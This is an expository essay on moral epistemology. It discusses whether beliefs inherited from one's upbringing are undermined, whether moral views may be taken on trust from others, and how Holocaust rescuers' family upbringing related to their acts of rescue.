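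Most philosophers think that basic moral truths could not have been different, so it may seem odd to ask what Ruth's parents would have taught her if killing chickens had been wrong. It is easier to imagine many moral claims, some true and some false, and ask how many of each an upbringing like hers would lead a child to accept.

Nobody knows these numbers for most moral claims, but we can estimate them for the food taboos in Fiji. More than 87% of the women said that a pregnant woman must avoid the five foods most likely to be toxic, and between 13% and 37% said the same of various harmless ones. Suppose that a woman learned as a girl to avoid some food, and that she would otherwise think it equally likely to be dangerous or harmless. If the women's answers reflect what girls learn, the probability that the food is dangerous rises to between 70% and 87%. Her upbringing is good evidence of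 the danger even though she can't say why the taboo exists.

By the same formula, the challenge proves little by itself. If Ruth's other evidence makes her belief 90% probable, an upbringing that is no evidence either way leaves it at 90%. She loses only the extra confidence she drew from how sure she and everyone she grew up with were. This may help with a dispute about whether learning a belief's origin is enough to weaken it. Joshua White (2016), in *The epistemology of enculturation*, argues that a belief does not become irrational merely because its holder's culture influenced it, even if she knows this. Silva (2018), in *Etiological information and diminishing justification*, argues that such knowledge can by itself reduce a person's justification. Both could be right, because someone who had counted her own conviction as evidence could lose that support and still have enough other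 evidence for her belief.

But Ruth's upbringing may also have influenced how she weighs the other evidence. She may find the arguments for eating chicken convincing because she grew up eating it, in which case she can't simply rely on them.

### Thinking that one was lucky

Someone with good reasons for a belief might say that its origin doesn't matter. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that people whose upbringing led them to a well-supported belief may "count it as a piece of luck". Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, replies that this would let people ignore even the clearest signs of error. If a woman learns that someone hypnotised her into believing that Portland is the capital of Maine, she should doubt that belief, although the hypnotist's methods have no bearing on where the capital is.

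But people are sometimes lucky and can know it. In an essay that Big Think republished, the philosopher Miriam Schoenfield imagines buying a thermometer at random and discovering that the shop sells many unreliable ones. She investigates and learns that hers comes from an excellent manufacturer. She can reasonably think she was lucky, because she checked the thermometer without relying on its readings.

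An atheist may feel lucky to have grown up among sensible, well-informed people, but her idea of who is sensible came from those same people. A believer could feel just as lucky to have grown up among people who knew God. Schoenfield concludes that the worry about upbringing arises only when someone has begun to doubt a belief and has set it aside, along with the arguments for it. Someone who keeps using all her usual arguments will naturally conclude that she was lucky. This point is correct, but it leaves open when a person ought to start doubting.

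### Philosophers who believe what their teachers believed

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen gave a reason to doubt that people who reason for themselves escape the challenge. In 1961 he chose Oxford over Harvard for his graduate work, mostly because Europe sounded more exciting. At Oxford he came to accept the distinction between analytic truths, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", which are true because of what the words mean, and synthetic truths, which also depend on what the world is like. He later noticed that people of his generation who had studied at Oxford mostly accepted this distinction, while those who had studied at Harvard mostly rejected it. Harvard's leading philosopher, W. V. Quine, was the distinction's most famous critic.

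The Harvard and Oxford students knew the same arguments about the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths. Cohen could not believe that the Harvard students had all happened to reach their teachers' conclusion by reasoning independently, and he had to admit the same about the Oxford students. This disturbed him, because having studied at Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

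The analytic–synthetic distinction makes a good test, even though it isn't a moral question, because the students had so little at stake in it. If training can settle what clever people think about the meanings of words, it can surely influence what they think about equality or abortion. People who hold what Cohen called nurtured beliefs have considered the grounds for them and still find them convincing, so examining a belief does not protect it from the challenge. Sidgwick's confidence in his axioms and Ruth's in her dinner are both open to it.

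Reasoning still gives a person something to check. If an Oxford philosopher finds a mistake in one of Quine's arguments, he can show it to someone from Harvard, who may come to agree. But the two groups had been showing each other such mistakes for years without much effect.

### Whether the challenge is only about disagreement

Roger White thinks that Cohen's real problem is disagreement. Anyone might have believed otherwise about anything, so that possibility alone doesn't set Cohen's belief apart. Cohen should be bothered that the professors at Harvard, who were intelligent and well informed, rejected the distinction, because their rejection is some reason to think it mistaken. It would be a reason even if he had formed his own view in complete isolation. On this account, the churchman should worry about what thoughtful people in Peking believe, but his own childhood gives him no further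 reason for doubt.

Vavova objects that a bad influence can be worrying even when nobody disagrees. If a dictator had brainwashed everybody, their agreement would be no comfort. Suppose, in a moral version of the case, that an empire teaches its children that conquest is glorious and has killed off every people who disagreed. If White were right, its citizens would have had more reason to doubt themselves before the last massacre than after it. It seems more likely that they had the same reason all along, which was that their rulers would have taught them this whether or not it was true.

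But White is right about many ordinary cases. Ruth may have given no thought to her upbringing until she met a Jain. If so, the disagreement alerts her to a possible error, and facts about how each of them grew up may help identify who made it.

Another reply appeals to permissivism, the view that the same evidence sometimes allows more than one rational response, which Schoenfield (2014) defends in *Permission to Believe*. For instance, two scientists may disagree about what killed the dinosaurs because one gives more weight to simplicity and the other to how much a theory explains. If both are rational, neither needs to be troubled that she would have held the other view if she had trained elsewhere. Schoenfield argues that permissivism therefore removes some worries about the influence of upbringing.

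According to Vavova, Schoenfield makes an exception for Cohen, since his discovery may suggest that he had reasoned in a way that broke his own standards. Vavova adds that even where permissivism is true, learning about an influence could still be evidence that a belief is false. This matters in ethics because Ruth and her Jain friend might both be reasonable, but they can't both be right about whether killing the chicken is wrong. If Ruth is mistaken, the reasonableness of her mistake does not reduce the harm to the chicken.

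### Good reason to think oneself mistaken

Vavova herself rejects the fourth premise. She thinks people must revise a belief when they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. The fourth premise requires much more, that they have good independent reason to think they are *not* mistaken. Nobody could meet that requirement for everything at once. To check whether our senses are reliable, for example, we would have to use our senses.

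She illustrates her principle with an experiment. A woman watches a video, reads some data on pet therapy for elderly patients, and concludes that the therapy works. She buys her grandmother a puppy. The researchers then write to tell her that subliminal images in the video primed half the participants to misread the data, but they can't tell her which half she was in.

Suppose that people who saw the ordinary video read the data correctly 90% of the time, and those who saw the altered one 50% of the time. Before the message, she could be 90% confident in her reading. Since half the participants were primed, she should now be (0.5 × 90%) + (0.5 × 50%) = 70% confident. If 30% had been primed, the figure would be 78%, and if 70% had been, 62%. She can't restore her confidence by looking at the data again and finding it just as compelling, because it would also seem compelling if she had been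 primed. The researcher who ran the study might have been primed by someone too, but the researcher has no evidence of this and so no reason to change her mind.

By this standard, whether Cohen should worry depends on what else he knows. Vavova imagines that a cook at one of the two universities slips antidepressants into the food, and that the drug causes false beliefs. If Cohen doesn't know which university it was, he should doubt himself. If he had evidence that Quine was so charismatic that students would believe anything he said, while the leading philosopher at Oxford was a bore, he could reasonably trust his own training more. In fact, Cohen thought the two departments equally good at finding philosophical truth. Since they disagreed, one of them must have been wrong, and he had no independent reason to think it was Harvard. Vavova concludes that he should have been less confident.

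Her account makes the third premise harder to establish, because Ruth needs some reason to think that her upbringing is about as trustworthy as a Jain one, or less so. Never having compared the two is not enough. People tend to think well of practices they enjoy, which is a reason to distrust what a family that loves roast chicken teaches about eating meat. But Jains traditionally teach that killing burdens the killer's soul and affects its later lives, and if Ruth has good grounds for doubting this, she also has a reason to distrust moral teaching that depends on it.

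Vavova's principle is least helpful to the people who most need correcting. To find out whether he is mistaken, a person has to set aside the beliefs in question and judge from the rest. Someone whose upbringing corrupted only his view of foreigners can do this, but someone whose upbringing corrupted all his moral beliefs has nothing left to judge from. Vavova accepts that her principle doesn't cover the second case. She can fairly say that no principle would help someone with nothing to reason from, but it is uncomfortable that more thorough corruption should leave a person with less reason to doubt himself.

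### Indoctrination

Some upbringings give people a more specific reason for doubt. In *The Origin of Belief*, DiPaolo and Simpson suggest that people who raise the genealogical challenge are often alleging that someone's beliefs come from indoctrination. They don't define the word exactly, but they describe its typical methods. Teachers who indoctrinate aim for unshakeable commitment to a creed. They discourage children from considering reasons to doubt it, teach them to trust people who share it and distrust people who don't, and lead them to associate rejecting it with disloyalty and fear.

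Everyone, whatever their creed, has reason to think that indoctrination usually produces false beliefs. A Catholic may believe that children whom Catholics indoctrinate are learning the truth, but he also thinks that the many children indoctrinated into other religions or atheism are not. If ten groups of equal size indoctrinate their children into ten incompatible creeds, at most one child in ten ends up with a true one. A person who discovers that she was one of these children therefore has a reason to doubt her creed, and it would be irrational for her to assume that she was among the few who were taught a true one.

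It may be hard for her to find out, because the most effective indoctrination goes unnoticed. DiPaolo and Simpson recommend asking relatives and old teachers how one was taught, and spending time in unfamiliar communities. They quote the philosopher Allen Buchanan, who at eighteen left the racist community he grew up in. He came to see that its outlook depended on false beliefs about natural differences between black and white people, and he felt bitterly betrayed by the parents, pastor and teachers he had trusted.

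This is probably the most useful version of the challenge, because people can investigate how they were taught. But it can't explain what disturbed Cohen, who wasn't indoctrinated and had heard the best arguments on both sides. The calculation about the ten creeds also works only for beliefs on which indoctrinators disagree. Strict sects of every kind drill their children not to steal or hit, and a child who learned these rules through fear has learned something true by a bad method. She has more reason to doubt whatever her sect taught that other sects denied.

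### Inherited beliefs that make reasoning possible

The replies so far treat upbringing as a source of beliefs that a person might check. Coliva argues that we can't treat every inherited belief this way, because we need some of them to check anything. She builds on Ludwig Wittgenstein's *On Certainty*, which compares some beliefs to door hinges, which have to stay in place for the door to turn. Historians, for example, take it for granted that the earth has existed for a very long time. They can't prove it from old documents, because they would first have to assume that the documents are old. Children usually absorb such beliefs along with what adults teach them directly.

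People hold these "hinges" because they grew up with them, but Coliva thinks this is a problem for only some of them. Her moral examples, which she offers tentatively, fall into three groups:

- "Killing for no reason is bad" is part of what it takes to engage in moral reasoning at all. If someone doubted it, we would not treat him as a rival authority, so it does not matter that we learned it as children.
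- "Slavery is wrong" was not always something people took for granted. It is now, because there are such strong reasons for it that most people regard the question as closed. Those reasons support the belief even if we first acquired it from our parents.
- "Eating meat is wrong" is a settled matter for many Jains and other vegetarians but not for most other people. Coliva suggests that neither side has reasons that the other should find stronger than its own. Where a vegetarian sees part of an unjustly killed animal, someone else just sees food. In such a case it does count against both sides that they believe what they grew up with.

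Coliva calls this last kind of dispute a deep disagreement and thinks that only something like a conversion could end it. Vavova wanted people to check whether their beliefs came from a reliable source, but Coliva replies that what counts as reliable may itself depend on beliefs that only one side accepts, as when a believer counts a vision as evidence and an atheist does not.

The account explains well why some inherited beliefs need no defense. Kelly and McGrath imagine a man who thinks morality requires him to kill at random, and his disagreement gives no one else a reason to be less sure that such killing is wrong. But very few killers act for no reason, so the belief that random killing is wrong settles hardly any real disputes.

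Coliva's line between slavery and meat is harder to defend. In Aristotle's time most people saw nothing wrong with slavery, and a slaveholder could have said that his opponents' arguments assumed what they were trying to prove. Coliva would answer that we now have cogent reasons against slavery. We do, but most of them were just as good then. A disagreement can therefore look deep because one side has not yet listened. The dispute over meat may also be less deep than she thinks. Ruth did not need a conversion to stop buying chickens from the sheds. An argument and some facts about farming were enough, given what she already believed about a cat.

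### Debunking one belief at a time

Philosophers have also tried to undermine whole groups of moral beliefs by tracing them to evolution, emotion or the way a question is worded. Kumar and May (2019), in *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs*, explain why these attempts tend to fail. To debunk a group of beliefs, one has to show that they rest mainly on some process and that this process is a bad guide to right and wrong, and it is hard to show both. The order in which people hear about cases is obviously a bad guide, but it doesn't determine most of their moral beliefs. One review of the experiments found that about 80% of moral intuitions stayed the same when researchers changed the order or wording. Evolution has influenced a far larger share of our moral beliefs, but it did so partly by making people care about fairness and other people's suffering, and these concerns are not bad guides.

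The general challenge to upbringing faces the same dilemma. If "upbringing" covers everything that parents and society do, it is the main source of most people's moral beliefs, but much of it is unobjectionable. Kumar and May observe that a child whose parents punish her in anger can learn a lot about morality if they get angry at lying, stealing and unfairness. If the word covers only threats and falsehoods, upbringing is a bad guide, but it isn't the main source of most people's moral beliefs.

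Kumar and May recommend a narrower kind of argument, which compares a person's judgements about two similar cases:

1. One difference between the cases is the main reason why she judges them differently.
2. That difference is morally irrelevant.
3. Therefore she is not justified in holding both judgements.

In their example, Frank condemns dog fighting but has no objection to factory farming. Suppose he discovers that he judges them differently only because he is familiar with dogs and has never known a pig. Familiarity doesn't affect how much an animal suffers, so he should change one of his judgements, though the argument doesn't establish which. If he is surer that dog fighting is wrong than that factory farming is acceptable, he should give up the second judgement. Frank may well be familiar with dogs because his parents kept one, so this is also a genealogical challenge, but he can answer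 it without doubting everything his parents taught him.

Experiments can help here because psychologists are better at finding out why people judge two cases differently than at finding all the causes of a single belief. Jay Musen's research suggests that people feel more obliged to save the child in Singer's pond than to save starving children abroad merely because the pond is nearby. In a 2011 study, Israeli judges granted parole in about 65% of cases just after a meal and in almost none just before one. If hunger caused the difference, the judges were treating similar prisoners differently for no good reason, although the figures can't show whether they were too harsh when hungry or too lenient when full. But critics soon pointed out that prisoners without lawyers, who tend to do worse, usually had their cases heard just before the breaks, which may explain the difference instead. The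 dispute illustrates why Kumar and May warn against relying on a single study.

One also has to describe the difference correctly. Someone who supports affirmative action for black applicants but not for white ones is probably responding to a history of mistreatment, which is morally relevant, even though she may seem to be responding to skin colour, which is not.

This method requires a person to have at least one sound belief with which to correct an unsound one. It would not work on someone whose upbringing had made him callous about everything, but few upbringings do that. A slaveholder who would be horrified to see his own children sold already has a belief that counts against what he does to other families. He will probably reply that those families are naturally different from his own, but that is a factual claim, and Buchanan learned that similar claims he had grown up with were false.

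## Whether moral views may be taken on trust

Buchanan took his community's racism on trust from his parents, pastor and teachers. Most people also take it on trust that the earth goes round the sun, so trust can't be the whole problem. But many philosophers think trust is out of place in ethics even when the trusted person is right. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, contrasts two things a friend might tell you. You can simply believe him if he says it is raining, but if he says some war is unjust, you would do better to think it through yourself, however trustworthy he usually is.

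The friend may know something about the war that you don't, such as that the government invented the attack it claims to be answering. If you accept his verdict for that reason, you are relying on his information. The puzzling case is what philosophers call pure moral deference, where you both know the same facts and you adopt his moral view merely because he holds it.

Few of the philosophers who object to taking moral views on trust think it is always wrong. Crisp holds that relying on someone else's word about morality is regrettable in one respect, but that other considerations may outweigh this. Fileva treats moral deference as "guilty until proven innocent", whereas deference about the weather needs no excuse.

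### Deferring and taking advice

In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Hills describes Eleanor, who has always enjoyed meat but has recently realised that eating it raises moral issues. Rather than think about them, Eleanor takes a reliable friend's word that eating meat is wrong. Hills would have no objection if Eleanor had treated the friend's opinion as advice, examined it and made up her own mind.

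Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, doubts that good advice always works like this. She imagines a couple, Tom and Sara, planning their wedding. Sara's parents have offered to pay less than half the cost, and the couple wonder whether it would be fair to ask Tom's richer parents to pay more. They would benefit if the answer were yes, so they don't trust their own judgement and ask a friend. If they then examine her answer themselves, self-interest could bias their judgement again. Sliwa thinks that people often ask for moral advice so that they can stop deliberating.

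She is right that people do this all the time and hardly anyone minds. But Tom and Sara are deferring to their friend. They would not be deferring if the friend had explained that fairness depends on what each family can afford, and they had seen that this was right.

### Whether deference leaves out understanding or virtue

Hills argues that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong without understanding why, so she couldn't say whether eating eggs is wrong too. Hills concludes that adults have strong reasons not to trust moral testimony.

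That conclusion is too strong. *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013), a blog post, accepts that testimony gives knowledge without understanding, but points out that this makes it less than ideal rather than bad. Eleanor lost no understanding by asking. Sliwa adds that a friend can help her understand by telling her the reason, for instance that farming is cruel.

In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagines an app that answers moral questions as reliably as a map app gives directions. He agrees with Hills that people who simply followed it would lack something, but he thinks understanding is only part of what they would lack. His character Urkel has mastered moral theory and can work out what any set of axioms implies, but nothing ever strikes him as right or wrong. He has to ask the app whether needless pain is bad, and can then explain and apply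 the answer expertly. Another character, Ursula, explains her actions badly and can't follow a sophisticated argument, but she reliably does the right thing and has the right feelings about it. Ursula does worse than Urkel on Hills's list of abilities, yet she seems the better person.

Howell's own explanation is that a virtue connects a person's beliefs with her feelings and motives, and that deference supplies only the belief. Someone who knows nothing about opera may accept an expert's word that *Aida* is great and still be bored by it. Similarly, a man may learn from the app that suffering is bad and remain unmoved when he sees it. His need to ask also suggests that something was wrong with him already.

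Sliwa agrees with this last point but draws a different conclusion. She describes a man who sees a child drowning and phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his expensive suit to save her. The man's ignorance is appalling, but given it, phoning is the best thing he could do.

Feeling doesn't explain the case of the war, because a woman may be distraught about the casualties and still not know whether the war is just. Fileva also observes that people often judge without feeling much, as when they call a distant famine terrible, or without understanding why, as when they object to pushing the man off the footbridge. Few of us mind when people judge in either of these ways, so long as they make the judgement themselves.

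She suggests that we object to deference because we expect people to take part in governing moral life together. Knutzen's *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency* develops a similar idea in more detail. If Tammy gives up meat because Sam told her to, she can still think of reasons against eating it when people ask, but these are afterthoughts. Her actual reason is that she trusts Sam, and Knutzen thinks this falls short of how people should justify themselves to each other. If a thousand people copy Sam, they add nothing to the discussion, and any mistake he makes spreads to all of them. Copying can spread mistakes in science too, but Knutzen argues that few laypeople could contribute to physics, whereas ordinary adults have the concepts and experience to contribute to moral debate. If so, Hanson's proposal to extend specialisation to morality would waste a great deal of good judgement.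 This explanation fits the case of the war better than Hills's or Howell's, since citizens have to argue with each other about whether to fight.

### Autonomy and authenticity

Kant told people to use their own understanding but still expected officers to obey orders. Wolff was stricter and held that a responsible person may do what someone else tells him, but never because he was told to. Howell objects that an adult can freely choose to defer and then freely act on what she has learned.

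Nguyen accepts Wolff's ban on obedience for the sake of argument, but he denies that it requires people to ignore what others think. A student who copies a classmate's mathematics homework is cheating, but he can do the work himself and then compare answers without cheating. If their answers differ, he has reason to doubt both. In the same way, Nguyen thinks eating meat is permissible but becomes less sure when a thoughtful friend disagrees. He learns from her that his reasoning may have gone wrong, which is a fact about himself and not a moral rule, so he thinks he can lower his confidence without adopting her belief.

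Brick (2024), in *Deference to Moral Testimony and (In)Authenticity*, tested a suggestion by the philosopher Andreas Mogensen that moral deference bothers people because it seems untrue to oneself. About 900 Americans each read one of four stories about Eleanor. They rated from 1 to 7 how positively they felt about her and how far they agreed that she was being true to herself:

| What Eleanor does | Feelings about her | True to herself |
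|---|---|---|
| Takes her friend's word that eating meat is wrong | 4.11 | 3.59 |
| Thinks about it and reaches the same conclusion | 4.81 | 5.09 |
| Takes her friend's word about how to cook meat | 4.94 | 4.85 |
| Looks into it and reaches the same conclusion | 4.94 | 5.60 |

People thought less of Eleanor when she deferred about morality but not when she deferred about cooking. Ratings of how true she was to herself statistically accounted for part of this difference, as Mogensen's suggestion predicts.

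The wording may also explain part of the result. Only the story about moral deference said that Eleanor asked her friend "rather than thinking further", so readers may have disliked her for seeming lazy. They didn't dislike her much, though, since a rating of 4 was neutral. The unease that philosophers are trying to explain may be milder among other people.

Even if Mogensen has explained the unease about moral deference correctly, that unease may not be a good reason to avoid deferring. He himself doubts that the ideal of authenticity can be defended. A cruel man who takes a kind friend's word about how to treat his employees may be untrue to himself, but his employees will be better off.

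### The risk of wronging other people

Elizabeth Anscombe argued in "Authority in Morals" (1962) that people can accept moral authority and still judge for themselves. A person can judge that someone else's moral advice is more reliable than her own unaided opinion, and follow it for that reason.

In *A defense of moral deference*, Enoch (2014) argues that a person may even have a duty to follow someone else's moral judgement. Moral mistakes usually hurt other people, so if she knows that someone else is less likely to make them, insisting on her own judgement exposes others to an avoidable risk. *Moral Deference*, a summary of Enoch's argument, says that deferring to an expert can be admirable as well as permissible.

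Suppose Clare faces 100 decisions, in each of which one option would wrong somebody and the other would not. She judges correctly 70% of the time, and her friend Martin 90% of the time. If she relies on herself she will wrong people 30 times, and if she always does what Martin says she will wrong them 10 times. If their mistakes are independent of each other, the 100 cases divide like this:

| | Martin is right | Martin is wrong | Total |
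|---|---|---|---|
| Clare is right | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Clare is wrong | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Clare and Martin disagree in 34 of the 100 cases, and deferring to Martin changes what Clare does only in those. Martin is right in 27 of the 34, or 79%. When they agree, they are right in 63 cases out of 66, or 95%. So even if Clare always intends to follow Martin, she has a reason to make up her own mind before she asks him, because she can trust his answer more when it matches hers.

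The numbers also make Nguyen's compromise hard to maintain. Suppose Clare concludes that a war is just and then learns that Martin thinks it unjust. If she has no other evidence and treats his disagreement purely as evidence about her own reliability, she should think there is only a 21% chance that she is right. A war that isn't just is unjust, so she should be 79% confident of Martin's view. She has reached this view by checking her reasoning, as Nguyen allows, but it is the same view she would have reached by deferring to Martin.

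In *Moral Reasons for Moral Beliefs*, Reisner and Van Weelden (2015) imagine a more urgent choice. Gillian is shipwrecked on an island whose inhabitants are at war with each other and with all visitors. She meets an islander who might mean her no harm, and she has no time to think about whether it would be wrong to shoot him with a harpoon gun. She could have brought a device that displays a moral expert's verdicts, or taken a pill that speeds up her own, less reliable, reasoning. Someone who thinks moral testimony gives us no reason to believe anything would have to recommend the pill, but the islander would presumably want her to have the device.

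Enoch's argument is convincing in such cases, but the calculation for Clare assumes that all mistakes are equally serious. If Martin's mistakes were on average more than three times as harmful as hers, she would do more harm by following him. The calculation also assumes that his overall record is a good guide to each question, but he might be excellent on promises and hopeless on wars.

Above all, it assumes that Clare knows how reliable she and Martin are. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that Martin is only a confident talker who is right half the time, rather than 90% of the time as he seems to be. She should then expect him to be right (0.5 × 90%) + (0.5 × 50%) = 70% of the time, which is no better than her own record. By Enoch's argument, she should defer only if she is more than 50% sure that he is as reliable as he seems.

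### How to recognise a better judge

Sarah McGrath argued in 2009 that it is especially hard to find out who judges well about morality. We can check a forecaster's predictions against the next day's weather, but we have to check a person's moral judgments against our own views about what is right.

Clare could badly misjudge Martin if she marked his answers against her own. They agree in 66 of the 100 cases, so she would give him 66% and might conclude that he was a slightly worse judge than she is, when he is much better. A friend who shared all her prejudices would score 100%. People who choose moral advisers according to how often the advisers agree with them are likely to choose ones who make the same mistakes they do.

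Sliwa replies that we can't check anyone's eyesight without relying on somebody's eyes, yet we believe what other people say they saw. Clare has no independent check on her own moral judgement either, so the lack of one is no reason to prefer her judgement to Martin's. She may also have reason to trust his judgement over her own without scoring his answers. She may know that she is biased, as Tom and Sara did, or that Martin has had more practice at noticing a certain kind of wrong, such as unfairness, because he grew up with many siblings.

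Hindsight can also help show whose moral judgement to trust. Enoch gives the example of a friend who, he came to see after his country's wars had begun, had judged them better than he had. Enoch's later judgement may still be wrong, but it is a better standard than his first reaction.

None of this helps Eleanor much, because thoughtful people disagree about meat, and another reliable friend might have told her the opposite. Sliwa accepts this. She compares Eleanor to someone who owns a painting that some experts attribute to Monet and others call a fake. The owner can't settle the matter by picking one expert. Fileva points out that if people who ask about obvious matters reveal their ignorance, and people who ask about controversial ones can't rely on the answer, it isn't clear when Sliwa thinks deference is acceptable. The best answer is probably in cases like Tom and Sara's, where the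 question isn't publicly controversial but is hard for them because they are involved. Much of the moral advice people need is about questions of this kind.

McGrath's difficulty can't be the only reason deference seems odd. Howell points out that we would feel uneasy about someone who followed the app even if everyone knew it was reliable. He also imagines a man with amnesia who discovers that he used to think abortion was wrong. It would be strange for the man to readopt the belief on that basis, although he has no reason to suspect his former self of lying.

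### What children take on trust

Hills's objection concerns adults who can think about moral questions for themselves. Young children can't choose between trusting their parents and working out morality alone. Anscombe thought that children must believe the adults who raise them as well as obey them, and she took this to show that there is authority in morals. Everyone who reasons about morality began by trusting someone, including people who now reject most of what they were taught.

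The case of an adult who still holds a belief she took on trust at six is less clear. Knutzen thinks how people form a moral belief matters much less than what sustains it later. If a friend tells him how far arctic foxes range in Kamchatka, he can believe it for twenty years on her word alone. But if she tells him it would be wrong to hunt them to extinction, and her word is still his only reason for believing it twenty years later, he has let himself down. He compares moral deference to training wheels, which children need at first and should eventually do without.

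Many inherited beliefs no longer rest on trust in the parents who taught them. When a girl whose parents made her return a borrowed bicycle on time reaches thirty, their opinion is no longer her reason for keeping her word. Howell observes that parents teach morality less by stating it than by encouraging some behaviour and discouraging the rest, hoping that the right feelings will follow. Hills similarly distinguishes teaching that passes on second-hand knowledge from teaching that gives the learner first-hand knowledge.

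One way to tell whether the woman still defers to her parents is to ask what she would do if they announced that promises don't matter. She would probably worry about her parents and go on keeping her promises. In that case she doesn't hold the view solely because they do, so she is no longer deferring.

That doesn't mean she understands why promises matter. Nguyen describes an example from the philosopher Philip Nickel, in which adults train a child through punishment without explaining anything. When she grows up, she returns what she borrows only because she still feels the force of her training. She isn't deferring to anyone, but she has no idea why she should return things.

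To understand why she should keep her promises, the woman with the bicycle would need a reason about promising itself, such as that people rely on her word when they make plans, and not just a reason to trust her parents. She would also have to be able to apply that reason to cases they never mentioned, such as a promise to someone who has since forgotten it, and recognise when something else outweighs it. She could have learned the reason from her parents, as long as she now sees why it is a good one. She would not have to trace it back to a first principle, since even Ross could not say why promises bind. She would not have to answer every objection either, but she would need to test her reason against some of them before her belief counted as examined.

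### Thinking for oneself when others know better

Matheson (2022), in *Why Think for Yourself?*, asks why anyone should work through a question that an expert has already answered. If an amateur wants an elaborate dessert to turn out well and Martha Stewart offers to make it, the amateur should let her. Likewise, if we want only the right answer to a question, we should leave it to the experts.

Matheson replies that we want more than the right answer. A logic student may know from her teacher that a rule is valid, but she gains something when she sees why. She is also better prepared for new evidence. A man who believes on a friend's word that butter is healthier than margarine won't know what to think if some of the research turns out to be flawed, because he doesn't know whether his friend relied on it. Similarly, if farms start treating animals much better, Eleanor won't know whether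 her friend's objection to eating meat still applies.

People who try and fail to answer a moral question may still learn the main arguments and become humbler about their own abilities. But Matheson doesn't think that working through a question entitles anyone to prefer their own answer to the experts'. In *What's Wrong with Moral Deference?* (2017), he imagines a student who thinks hard about vaccines and concludes that they cause autism. The student has done something worthwhile but should still believe the doctors. Matheson thinks that wrestling with life's important questions is valuable in itself, and that a person can do it and then defer to experts.

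The case for thinking before deferring gets stronger the more often someone defers. Covaci (2019), in *Against Moral Deference*, argues that people who repeatedly defer miss the practice they need to become good at deciding what to do. Clare can get this practice without putting anyone at greater risk by forming her own view, comparing it with Martin's, following his if they disagree, and then trying to work out why he was right. If she never works it out, he may be wrong on that question.

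When experts disagree, Matheson recommends suspending judgement, but Ruth still has to decide what to eat. Enoch's concern with risk may help her even if she can't decide whom to trust. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that it is wrong to kill a chicken for food, and almost no chance that it is wrong to eat lentils, she is less likely to do wrong by eating the lentils. Whether that is reason enough to give up her Sunday chicken depends on how serious a wrong the killing would be and how much the meal matters to her.

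## How people who reason and people who inherit behave

Moral beliefs do little good if people don't act on them, so it matters whether people who reason about morality behave better than those who inherit their beliefs from their families. Ruth, for example, may decide that she ought to give up her Sunday chicken and then go on eating it. The closest evidence comes from people who hid Jews from the Nazis, professors of ethics, and students who had just discussed whether it is wrong to eat meat.

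### People who rescued Jews

In 1942 Nazi forces murdered nearly all the Jews of the Bobowa ghetto in Poland, including the family of twelve-year-old Samuel Oliner. As Oliner recounts in *Ordinary Heroes* (2001), a peasant named Balwina Piecuch took him in, gave him a new name and taught him the catechism so he could pass as a Catholic farmhand. He became a sociologist, and in *The Altruistic Personality* (1988) he and his wife Pearl, an educational psychologist, investigated how people like Piecuch differed from their neighbours.

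Their team interviewed 406 rescuers and 126 people who had not rescued anyone. Westhues, in a 1996 review of *The Altruistic Personality*, writes that the team matched the groups by age, sex, education and where people had lived during the war. The theologian James Fowler, in his First Things review *The Psychology of Altruism*, reports that Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, had already verified 95% of the rescuers, largely through the testimony of people they had saved. Each interview covered more than 450 items, from childhood punishments to wartime friendships. Of the 126 non-rescuers, 53 said they had nonetheless joined the resistance or given Jews some help.

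The Oliners sorted the rescuers by what had moved them to act. Oliner, Oliner and colleagues (1992), in *Embracing the Other*, describe the same motives and quote rescuers who illustrate them:

| Motive | Share of rescuers | One rescuer's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The norms of a group | 52% | "Because I was a Christian. It was our duty" |
| Empathy | 37% | "When I saw a mother with a child, how could I refuse?" |
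| Principle | 11% | "The reason is because each man is equal" |

These figures seem to favour inherited morality. Rescuers in the top row did what they thought their church, family or political movement required. Only about one rescuer in nine acted on principle, and according to *Embracing the Other*, people who do so have mostly worked out the principle by their own intellectual and moral effort.

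But the categories don't separate people who inherited their morality from people who reasoned about it. Fowler objects that the largest group mixes people who feared what their congregation would think with people who had reflected on the gospel and chosen to live by it. The psychologists who devised the categories also admitted that a norm is hard to distinguish from a principle once it has become part of someone's identity.

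Principles can come from home, too. Jazwinski and Hill (1999), in *The Lessons of Holocaust Rescue for Teaching the Psychology of Altruism*, discuss Corrie ten Boom, a Dutch woman who hid Jews behind a false wall in her bedroom. They think she acted on the principle that life is sacred, which they trace to her family. Her grandfather had taught his children to love and respect Jews. Her parents took in malnourished children after the First World War, and when the Nazis made Dutch Jews wear a yellow star, her father queued for one as well. So we can't infer from the 11% and 52% figures how many rescuers had reasoned for themselves and how many had not.

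### What the rescuers learned at home

The Oliners gave parents much of the credit for rescuers' actions. In a passage that appears in Facing History & Ourselves' *Understanding Rescue*, they wrote that chance sometimes gave people an opportunity to help, but that values learned from their parents "prompted and sustained their involvement". Rescuers more often recalled parents who taught them to care for other people, while bystanders more often recalled lessons in obedience and making a living.

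Their parents had also corrected them differently. Rescuers most often described this correction with the word "explained". Fewer of them remembered their parents hitting them, and fewer thought their parents had punished them merely to vent their anger. The Oliners argued that a parent who could use force but gives a reason instead is showing the child how the strong should treat the weak. They also thought children raised this way are more likely to make their parents' standards their own.

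This supports inheriting moral beliefs when parents pass on some of the reasons along with the rules, much as Annas would want, but not when they expect children to obey without asking why.

Fewer than one person in 200 under Nazi occupation took part in rescue, so even a good upbringing can't have made it likely. If having parents who explained things tripled someone's chance of becoming a rescuer, from 0.4% to 1.2%, nearly 99% of people with such parents would still not have rescued anyone.

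Opportunity also mattered. About two thirds of the rescuers began only after someone asked for help or they met someone in need. Varese and Yaish (2000), in *The importance of being asked*, reanalysed data on people who did and did not rescue Jews and found that a direct request made rescue much more likely. Few people who were asked refused. However, Jews tended to approach people they knew or people recommended by a trusted go-between, so the low refusal rate doesn't show that most bystanders would have agreed. Still, some bystanders may have shared the rescuers' values but never been asked.

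### Whether independence of mind protects against tyranny

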